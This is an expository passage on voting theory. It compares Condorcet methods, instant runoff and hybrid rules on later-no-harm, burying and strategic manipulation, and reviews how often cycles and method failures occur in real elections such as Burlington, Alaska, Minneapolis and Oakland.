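Candidate a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 3. Any method has to elect somebody, and the three candidates are in the same position, so suppose a wins, alone or in a tie. Now the two voters who ranked only a add c as their second choice. This does not change a's contests, so c still beats a. But c now also beats b, by 5 to 4, which makes c the Condorcet winner, and a loses. If b or c had won instead, the two voters who ranked only that candidate could make it lose in the same way.

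Later-no-help fails for a similar reason. Suppose two voters have each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and one voter has each of acb, bac and cba. There is again a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 5 to 4, so suppose that a is a winner. If the two abc voters had ranked only a, c would have beaten b by 4 to 3 and still beaten a, so c would have won. Their lower choices helped a by giving b enough votes to beat c, which is also how burying works, although these two voters are honest.

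Under a Condorcet method, if *a* is the Condorcet winner, *a*'s supporters can add any names below *a* without changing any of *a*'s contests, so *a* still wins. Adding a second choice can make the first choice lose only if the first choice was winning without beating every other candidate head-to-head.

### Whether later-no-harm matters more than the winner criterion

Woodall noted that supporters of transferable votes usually think later-no-harm very important. They argue that ranked ballots are useful only if voters rank more than one candidate. If a second choice might defeat the first, candidates will tell their supporters to rank nobody else, and if enough voters do so, the election becomes a plurality vote. A simple guarantee may reassure voters more than a statement that harm is possible but unlikely. Supporters of instant runoff can add that ignoring lower choices until they are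 needed, which gives the method later-no-harm, also prevents burying.

The philosopher Michael Dummett called the property "quite unreasonable". One reason to agree is that a method can satisfy it only by ignoring information already on the ballots. In Alaska, instant runoff eliminated Begich without counting the second choices of voters who ranked Palin or Peltola first.

An honest ballot can also hurt the voter who casts it under a method that satisfies later-no-harm. To stop Peltola, some of Palin's voters would have had to rank another candidate above their favorite, which is a larger sacrifice than leaving a lower ranking blank.

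The case for Condorcet methods seems stronger when voters are mostly honest. As with participation, ranking another candidate under a Condorcet method can hurt a voter's first choice only if there is a cycle before or after that ranking is added, while instant runoff can fail to elect a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. The case for instant runoff is better if many voters would bury rivals, since under a margin-based method this could create cycles that would not exist if everyone voted honestly. The hybrids give up later-no-harm but keep much of instant runoff's resistance to burying, so they are a natural compromise.

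### How often a group of voters could change the result

Most comparisons of methods measure how often some group could get a result that all its members prefer by changing their ballots, while the other voters remain honest and don't react. In *Statistical evaluation of voting rules*, Green-Armytage and colleagues applied this test to three-candidate elections from six sources and found instant runoff and the hybrids the most resistant to strategic voting. The largest source was the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. Taking every set of three politicians from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008 produced 126,637 elections. American surveys supplied another 847, and four mathematical models generated the rest.

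They also proved that electing the Condorcet winner first, and using the original method only when there is none, almost never makes a method easier to manipulate. The one condition is that under the original method, a majority that knows the other ballots can elect anyone it likes. For instant runoff, leaving draws aside, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that no group can gain by lying under instant runoff. The winner, w, must be the Condorcet winner, because otherwise a majority would prefer some rival and could elect that rival.
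2. Condorcet-IRV therefore elects w too. Suppose a group lies to elect y instead.
3. Everyone who prefers w to y still ranks them that way, so w still beats y, and y is not the Condorcet winner on the new ballots.
4. So y can only have won through the fallback, which is instant runoff. But then the same lie would have worked under instant runoff, which contradicts step 1.

With three candidates, the two methods are open to manipulation in exactly the same elections.

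Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, calls this resilience intriguing because instant runoff is neither a Condorcet method nor monotonic. The paper explains it with the *super Condorcet winner*, a candidate who has more than an equal share of the first places whichever rivals remain. That means more than a third among three candidates, more than a quarter among four, and so on. Voters who want to elect x instead already prefer x to this candidate, so while x remains, none of the candidate's first places come from them. However they vote, the candidate keeps an above-average share and cannot come last. In the first burying election, b has 4 of 11 first places and is a super Condorcet winner, but in the second b has only 2 and is not.

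Under margin-based methods, a Condorcet winner needs more support to be safe from burying. Suppose w is the Condorcet winner in a Minimax election and a group wants x to win instead. Its members already rank x above w, so they can't add to x's votes against w. They have to bring w's votes against some third candidate, y, down to the number x has against w. They can remove all of w's votes against y except those from voters who rank w above both x and y. If those voters outnumber the ones who prefer x to w, for every choice of x and y, w is safe. In the first burying election, only 4 voters rank b above both rivals, and 5 prefer a to b, so b is not safe. The same condition protects the winner under Ranked Pairs and Schulze.

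Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, quantifies these conditions with a simple model. Each voter has some probability, θ, of holding one particular ranking, and otherwise holds a random one. In a very large electorate, each method has a threshold value of θ below which a group can almost always change the result and above which it almost never can.

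The Minimax threshold takes one line of algebra. The share of voters who rank the favorite above two given rivals is θ + (1 − θ)/3, and the share who prefer a given rival to the favorite is (1 − θ)/2. These are equal when θ = 1/7. No Condorcet method at all can be manipulated if more than half of the voters rank the favorite above any two rivals, and θ + (1 − θ)/3 = 1/2 gives θ = 1/4. The thresholds for m candidates are:

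| Method | Threshold | With five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Condorcet-IRV | 0 | 0% |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, bottom-two-runoff IRV | 1/7 | 14% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 20% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 23% |
| Black, Copeland | 1/4 | 25% |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 50% |

Under burying, bottom-two-runoff IRV behaves like Ranked Pairs rather than like the other methods based on instant runoff. A buried candidate can fall into the bottom two and lose there to the decoy, as b did in the first burying election.

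The model makes instant runoff look better in one respect, because the model's favorite tends to have the most first places. This leaves out the broadly acceptable candidate with few first places, the kind of candidate instant runoff typically harms. Durand therefore also tested the methods on real data, using 2,243 elections between films, built from Netflix users' ratings, and 162 American elections that used instant runoff. Both sets cover elections with 3 to 11 candidates.

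The methods ranked much as they had in the model. In the Netflix elections, instant runoff was open to manipulation in less than 12 percent of cases for every number of candidates. Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze came next and were within half a percentage point of one another, so resistance to strategy is no reason to choose one over another. Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny did about as well as these three with three candidates but worse with more, and Black and Copeland did worse still. The American elections were much less open to manipulation under most methods, but the order was similar.

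In earlier simulations with the same films and American elections, instant runoff and all five hybrids came within three percentage points of one another. There is therefore strong evidence that the hybrids resist strategic voting better than margin-based methods do, but only weak evidence that any one hybrid resists it better than the others.

These figures count opportunities to lie successfully, not actual lies. To use one, a group of thousands would have to know roughly how everybody else was voting, agree on a plan and hope that the other side did not respond. The figures also make no distinction between a lie that elects a Condorcet winner whom instant runoff would have passed over and a lie that defeats one, which is the usual result when burying succeeds.

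### How many votes a lie is worth

Berker and colleagues propose a measure that needs no assumptions about how voters' opinions are distributed. A method's *manipulation leverage* is the number of extra honest votes, all with the same ranking as a given voter's, that is always enough to get that voter a result at least as good as their best lie would.

For any method that elects a majority's first choice, n − 1 extra copies of a voter's honest ballot are enough for honesty to do at least as well as lying in an election with n voters, since the voter's favorite then has a majority. Black's method can need all n − 1. Suppose that of 11 voters, 1 ranks the candidates abcd, 5 rank them bcda and 5 rank them cdab. If the first voter lies and ranks b first, b has 6 first places and wins. If the voter is honest, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so Black's method uses Borda points and elects c.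 With eight extra abcd voters, c still wins. With nine, a, b and c tie on points, and the tie-break could still elect c. With ten, a has a majority and wins, which the first voter prefers to the win for b that lying would have produced.

No Condorcet method can do much better, because of the cycle that opened this section. Take 1 abc voter, 5 bca voters and 5 cab voters, and add 4 more abc voters. Each ranking now has 5 supporters, and whoever wins, one of the three groups gets its last choice. If the abc group does, the first voter would have done better to lie and rank b first, which would have elected b outright in the original election. If another group does, the same argument works after relabeling the candidates. A lie can therefore help a voter more than 4 extra votes would, and in general the leverage of a Condorcet method is at least (n − 1)/2 when n is odd. For even n, Berker and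 colleagues prove a lower bound of roughly n/3.

For an election with 101 voters and four candidates, their results give these figures:

| Method | Extra honest votes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Borda | At most 2 |
| Plurality | 50 |
| Any Condorcet method | Between 50 and 100 |
| Minimax | Between 67 and 69 |
| Copeland | 99 or 100 |
| Black | 100 |
| Instant runoff | 100 |

For Minimax, the general figure is about (m − 2)n/(m − 1), which gets closer to n as the number of candidates grows. Borda's figure is m − 2 regardless of the number of voters. Berker and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a lower figure for electorates of every size if it treats all voters alike and gives every candidate some chance of winning.

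This order is almost the reverse of the one from the simulations, in which instant runoff did best and Borda did far worse. The simulations count the elections in which a group of any size could succeed, while the leverage describes one voter in the most favorable election possible, where a single ballot decides the outcome. Hardly anyone in a city election is ever in that position, so the simulations are the better guide there. In a committee of eleven whose members know one another's views, the leverage describes a more realistic risk, under both Black's method and instant runoff.

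## How often these failures occur in real elections

Under a Condorcet method, most of the failures in earlier sections occur only when there is no Condorcet winner, or when a group of voters could remove the Condorcet winner by joining or leaving the electorate or changing their ballots. Their frequency therefore depends mostly on how often cycles occur.

### Elections without a Condorcet winner

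As of September 2025, Holliday knew of only two elections without a Condorcet winner among more than 300 single-winner American political elections with ranked ballots. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined a larger set and found the same two. The table combines their counts with results from a survey-based study described below.

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
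| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| National elections in 59 countries, from surveys | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Polls on an online voting service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The American figure includes 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, so treating them as single-seat elections assumes that voters would have ranked the candidates the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar rate, 13 of 1,171 elections, most of which also filled several seats.

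The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which anyone can use to hold a ranked vote. Many are small, and those with a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots and nine options, so draws are common. A draw can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8 percent of those with at least 300.

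How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats sports results and rankings of cities as elections alongside political ones. Overall, 86 percent have a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of the city rankings do. Another 28 percent of the city rankings have a city that draws with at least one other and loses to none.

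### The two American cycles

In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab head-to-head by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. All three beat the other two candidates by thousands. Instant runoff eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah.

The other cycle was in the 2022 election for District 4 of the Oakland school board, which had three candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The county registrar first announced that Resnick had won, then found an error in the instant runoff count and declared Hutchinson the winner by 256 votes. (Todd and Volić's count differs slightly from the official one.)

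These margins and the first-place votes show whom other methods would have elected:

| Method | Minneapolis | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Condorcet-IRV and the other four hybrids | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Baldwin | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze, River, Stable Voting, Split Cycle | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Smith-Minimax, Kemeny, Nanson, most wins then smallest loss | Arab | Hutchinson |
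| Black, bottom-two-runoff IRV | Arab | Resnick |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

Every method in the table except instant runoff meets both Condorcet criteria, yet those methods disagree with each other in both elections. Black's method elects Resnick only because Resnick's margins total 258 and Hutchinson's total 253. That gap is smaller than the discrepancy between the two counts, so the official ballots might give a different result.

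Neither race was an ordinary contest between left and right. The Oakland candidates ran without party labels, and the three leaders in Minneapolis were a Green, a Democratic Socialist and a member of the state's Democratic party. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but cycles may be more likely in local races and party primaries than in contests between parties.

### National elections reconstructed from surveys

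Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so researchers have to infer voters' rankings from other data. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, national surveys taken after elections. Respondents had rated how much they liked up to nine parties or candidates, from 0 to 10. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, counting equal ratings as ties and placing anyone unrated at the bottom. They then compared every pair of parties or candidates as if the whole country were one district.

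The data covered 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,730 respondents each. None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. One presidential election did, in Peru in 2011. Weighting the respondents to match how the population had voted removed the cycle and made Alejandro Toledo the Condorcet winner.

A sample can miss a cycle or create one by chance. To measure this, 10,000 new samples were drawn with replacement from each election's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no sample contained a cycle of this kind. Adding small random changes to every rating, which breaks ties, made little difference.

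Their explanation for this stability is easiest to follow in the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. Reversing only one of these small margins would still leave a Condorcet winner. Reversing these margins to create a cycle would require the Greens to beat the VVD and the VVD to beat D66. The only strict ranking that helps with both is Greens, VVD, D66, which about 5 percent of respondents held. Most other additional voters would help one reversal while hindering the other, or hinder both.

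People may rate a party in a survey differently from how they would rank it on a real ballot, and national party ratings leave out local candidates. The study also excludes most American presidential elections, because the surveys covered only two candidates. Barbaro and Kurella cite earlier work that found probable cycles in the American election of 2016 and the Danish election of 1994. They also cite a 2025 study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no party that beat every other, although each had at least one that lost to none. The evidence for a low rate is therefore stronger for cycles than for elections without a strict Condorcet winner.

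### Why simulations produce more cycles

Many simulations assume that every voter is equally likely to hold every possible ranking, independently of the others. Voting theorists call this model *impartial culture*. For three candidates and a very large electorate, the frequency of cycles takes only a few lines to calculate:

1. A voter who prefers a to b is more likely than not to prefer a to c as well. The two preferences agree two thirds of the time, which gives a correlation of 1/3.
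2. In a large electorate, the two margins behave like normally distributed variables with that correlation. The probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304.
3. Any of the three candidates could be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that there is one is 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2 percent.

If every ranking of the candidates is equally likely, 8.8 percent of three-candidate elections with many voters have a cycle. The figure rises to 17.5 percent for four candidates and about 25 percent for five. The American elections in Todd and Volić's data average five candidates, and 0.4 percent of them had no Condorcet winner.

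The difference comes from impartial culture's assumption that the electorate has no leanings, which leaves every contest to chance however many people vote. If slightly more voters prefer a to b than the reverse, the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random variation grows only with its square root. In a large enough electorate, the leanings therefore decide every contest, and a cycle occurs only if the leanings form one. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman proved in 2003 that with three candidates and very large electorates, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely, unless the leanings are cyclic. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites their result.

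Majority preferences in real elections are seldom cyclic because voters tend to agree about how the candidates differ, even when they disagree about which is best. Suppose all the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and every voter prefers candidates closer to their own position. The candidate closest to the median voter then beats every other candidate one-on-one. Real voters follow this pattern only roughly, but that is enough to make cycles rare. In the Dutch election, about 80 percent of respondents had rankings that fit a left-right order of the three parties, and fewer than 20 percent ranked D66, the party in the middle, last. Across 249 elections, Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents consistently gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position.

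Simulations remain useful for comparing voting methods in elections where the methods can disagree, but they are poor at predicting how often such elections occur.

### Burlington and Alaska

Instant runoff has failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two well-documented American elections. The head-to-head figures below cover the last three candidates in each race and come from the ballot tables in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023).

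| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Votes | Alaska special election, August 2022 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 to 3,477 | Begich against Peltola | 87,888 to 79,446 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,668 | Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,621 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,314 to 4,064 | Peltola against Palin | 91,265 to 86,044 |

(For Begich against Peltola, the text of their paper gives 93,052 votes to 79,558, which does not fit its own table. Foley's count, quoted in an earlier section, is within a few hundred votes of the table.)

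In both elections, instant runoff eliminated a candidate whom many voters ranked second, the Democrat Andy Montroll in Burlington and the Republican Nick Begich in Alaska, because each had the fewest first places of the three. Bob Kiss then won the final round in Burlington, and Mary Peltola won it in Alaska. In Burlington, the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first places, with 3,297 to 2,982 for Kiss and 2,554 for Montroll, but lost to both of them head-to-head. If Wright had not run, Montroll would have won.

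Both elections also show that instant runoff fails monotonicity. In Burlington, if 450 people who voted only for Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second had moved Kiss to first place, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

Graham-Squire and McCune looked for these failures in 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. Instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 elections that had one. It failed monotonicity in four elections. In three of them, extra support would have made the winner lose, and in two, less support would have made a loser win; the Minneapolis election had both problems. In one election, in Alaska, some voters would have done better to stay home. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*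 (2024) reports similarly low counts for 361 elections: five in which extra support would have made the winner lose, three in which less support would have made a loser win, and two in which some voters would have done better to stay home.

These rates would be even lower if they included elections won by a first-round majority, but the Scottish ballots suggest that they could be higher with more candidates. In 52 of the 1,171 elections in the ballot truncation study, the Condorcet winner would not have won an instant runoff, no matter how many rankings officials counted.

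Instant runoff nearly always elects the Condorcet winner, though the exceptions are elections people remember. The American data contain two such exceptions, in Burlington and Alaska, and two cycles, in Minneapolis and Oakland. The exceptions outnumber the cycles only if the Scottish ballots are included. A Condorcet method would have elected an obvious winner in Burlington and Alaska, but no method has an obvious answer in Minneapolis or Oakland.

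### Condorcet losers who came first

Plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser, but researchers can seldom document this because plurality ballots do not show lower preferences. Barbaro and Kurella found one example among their 41 presidential elections. Vicente Fox won Mexico's 2000 election, but according to survey ratings he was the Condorcet loser, and the Condorcet winner was Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, who finished third. The evidence comes from one survey, and placing unrated candidates last may have affected these findings.

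In parliamentary elections, the nearest equivalent is a Condorcet loser that becomes the largest party. In 2011 the Swiss People's Party won more votes than any other party while losing every head-to-head comparison. The Condorcet loser joined the government after 13 percent of the elections held under proportional representation, 6 percent of those under mixed systems, and none of the 26 under plurality rules. A Condorcet loser in government is less anomalous than one elected president, since proportional representation exists partly to give minorities a share of power.

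Burlington was nearly an American case. Plurality would have elected Wright, who lost head-to-head to both main rivals but was not the Condorcet loser of the full field.

Minimax, the main Condorcet method that fails the loser criterion, can elect a Condorcet loser only when there is no Condorcet winner. It could therefore have done so in at most 16 of the 1,936 American, Scottish and Australian elections, or 0.8 percent.

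### How often a ballot defeats its own favorite

Black's method, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and many others fail positive involvement, so a new ballot can make the candidate it ranks first lose. A Condorcet winner who gains first-place votes is still the Condorcet winner, so under a Condorcet method this failure can happen only when there was no Condorcet winner before the new ballot was added.

In Oakland, Black's method elects Resnick on Todd and Volić's count of the ballots. If 47 more people had voted, ranking Resnick first, Hutchinson second and Manigo third, Hutchinson would have beaten Manigo by one vote and Resnick by 252, becoming the Condorcet winner. The 47 extra votes for Resnick would have made Resnick lose. Bottom-two-runoff IRV fails in the same way. Ranked Pairs and Schulze cannot fail this way with three candidates, because they then elect the same candidate as Minimax.

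Holliday and Pacuit simulated 50,000 elections for each combination of candidate and voter numbers, mostly under impartial culture. They first looked for elections in which some voter's favorite would have won if that voter had stayed home. These became more common as they added candidates and, above 20 voters, less common as they added voters. When they instead added one randomly chosen ballot to a random election, failures were about ten times rarer, because most voters cannot cause one.

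They also compared two probabilities. The first is the chance that new voters make a candidate lose when they rank that candidate first, which is zero for a method that satisfies positive involvement. The second is the chance that new voters make a candidate lose whatever their ranking. For Copeland, Baldwin and Nanson, the first was a surprisingly large fraction of the second, and the fraction grew with the number of candidates. Three other models of how voters rank the candidates gave the same general result.

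An election officer can use the low rates to estimate how many results the problem will affect, which in a city election is almost none. The fractions describe what a vote does in the rare cases when it matters. Those cases are more common in committees, so the fractions are a better reason to worry about the problem there.

Simulations of the other participation failures gave similar results. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), cited by Holliday and Pacuit, tested six Condorcet methods. With four candidates, some voter would have done better by staying home in fewer than 4 percent of elections under every method except Copeland's. The rate rose sharply with more candidates.

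### How often the methods disagree

Methods that meet both criteria could have disagreed in at most 0.4 percent of the American elections, 1.3 percent of the Scottish ones and none of the Australian ones, since the rest had a Condorcet winner. Even without a Condorcet winner, they often agree, because many of them, including Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny, elect the candidate with the smallest loss in a three-candidate cycle.

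Todd and Volić compared methods in the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Their method, BallotRank, adapts the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. Each candidate starts with an equal share of support. Candidates repeatedly pass some of their support to those who beat them, in proportion to the margins, and keep a little based on the size of their own victories. In its undamped form, BallotRank meets both criteria. In a three-candidate cycle, it elects the candidate with the highest ratio of total winning margins to losing margin. In Oakland, Hutchinson's ratio is 299 to 46, or 6.5, compared with 1.86 for Resnick and 0.08 for Manigo.

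They report that Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze agreed with one another in every case except two with ties, while BallotRank matched them in only six of the 16. The BallotRank figure is doubtful because the margins contradict three results in their table of winners. The table has Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze electing Worlobah in Minneapolis, Flanagan in the Govan ward of Glasgow and Sam Payne in a 2022 Aberdeenshire election. In Aberdeenshire, for example, the three candidates in the cycle lost by 9, 14 and 70, and Payne had the loss of 70. The candidates with the smallest losses, whom the three methods should elect, were Arab, Dornan and Moray Grant. BallotRank elects them too, so it agrees with the others in at least nine of the 16.

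In Barbaro and Kurella's data, Condorcet methods disagree with the methods countries use now much more often than they disagree with each other. The Condorcet winner became president in 78 percent of presidential elections and was the largest party in 61 percent of elections under proportional representation. Borda winners were also Condorcet winners 93 percent of the time.

### Whether cycles would stay rare

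This evidence may mean that the choice among Condorcet methods hardly matters for public elections, so simplicity should decide it. However, the evidence comes from voters who had no reason to create cycles, because instant runoff and plurality do not reward burying a rival. Most Condorcet methods sometimes do, so parties using them might learn to tell their supporters whom to bury, or nominate candidates who are useful as decoys.

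The Alaska ballots show how hard it would have been to defeat Begich through strategic ranking under Ranked Pairs, Schulze or any other method that elects the candidate with the smallest loss in a three-candidate cycle. If 21,409 of the 47,407 Peltola supporters who ranked Begich second had ranked Palin second instead, Palin would have beaten Begich by more than 5,221 votes. Palin's only loss would then have been to Peltola, by 5,221 votes, while Peltola lost to Begich by 8,442, so Palin, the last choice of those Peltola supporters, would have won. The tactic would not have helped Palin's supporters either. If 4,222 of them had ranked Begich below Peltola, Peltola would have beaten both rivals.

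In general, burying can elect a candidate this way only if that candidate beats the decoy by a larger margin than they lose to the Condorcet winner. Kiss also fails this condition in Burlington, because he lost to Montroll by 590 votes and beat Wright by only 250. A weaker decoy makes the condition easier to meet, but then many more voters have to rank the Condorcet winner below someone with little support.

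Voters also seem slow to adapt. Alaska held a regular election for the same seat in November 2022, three months after the special election, with the same three candidates and a fourth who got less than 2 percent. Palin's supporters had just seen that ranking her first could give Peltola the seat. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, and Peltola won, this time as the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as evidence that voters rarely act on such opportunities, even with the best possible information.

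This evidence is indirect because it concerns a different kind of strategy under a different method. Myers's polls are more direct evidence, since their users know that a Condorcet method will count the ballots, and the larger polls still nearly always have a Condorcet winner. But little is at stake in most of them, and no party is giving instructions. The first reading is better supported for now. Ruling out the second would require a government to use a Condorcet method in contested elections for several cycles. A jurisdiction that expects organized parties to bury rivals therefore has a reason to prefer a hybrid, which is more resistant to burying.

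### Who uses these methods

Most current users of these methods are private organizations, such as those that have adopted the Schulze method, and people who run online polls. Public use is rare, but the Spanish town of Silla has used one in referendums.

Todd and Volić wrote in January 2026 that ranked ballots were gaining ground in the United States, citing New York City's primaries and new reforms in Hawaii and the District of Columbia. They noted that most Americans take ranked choice voting to mean instant runoff or its multi-seat version. Proposals to count the same ballots by a Condorcet method have come mainly from scholars. Holliday lists Eric Maskin, Amartya Sen, Edward Foley and Nicolaus Tideman among them.

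Holliday sees the best chance for adopting a Condorcet method in the campaigns for "Final Four" and "Final Five" elections, which have the most momentum among the ranked-ballot reforms. Alaska already holds elections of this kind, so it could adopt a Condorcet method by changing how officials count the ballots, without changing how voters fill them in.
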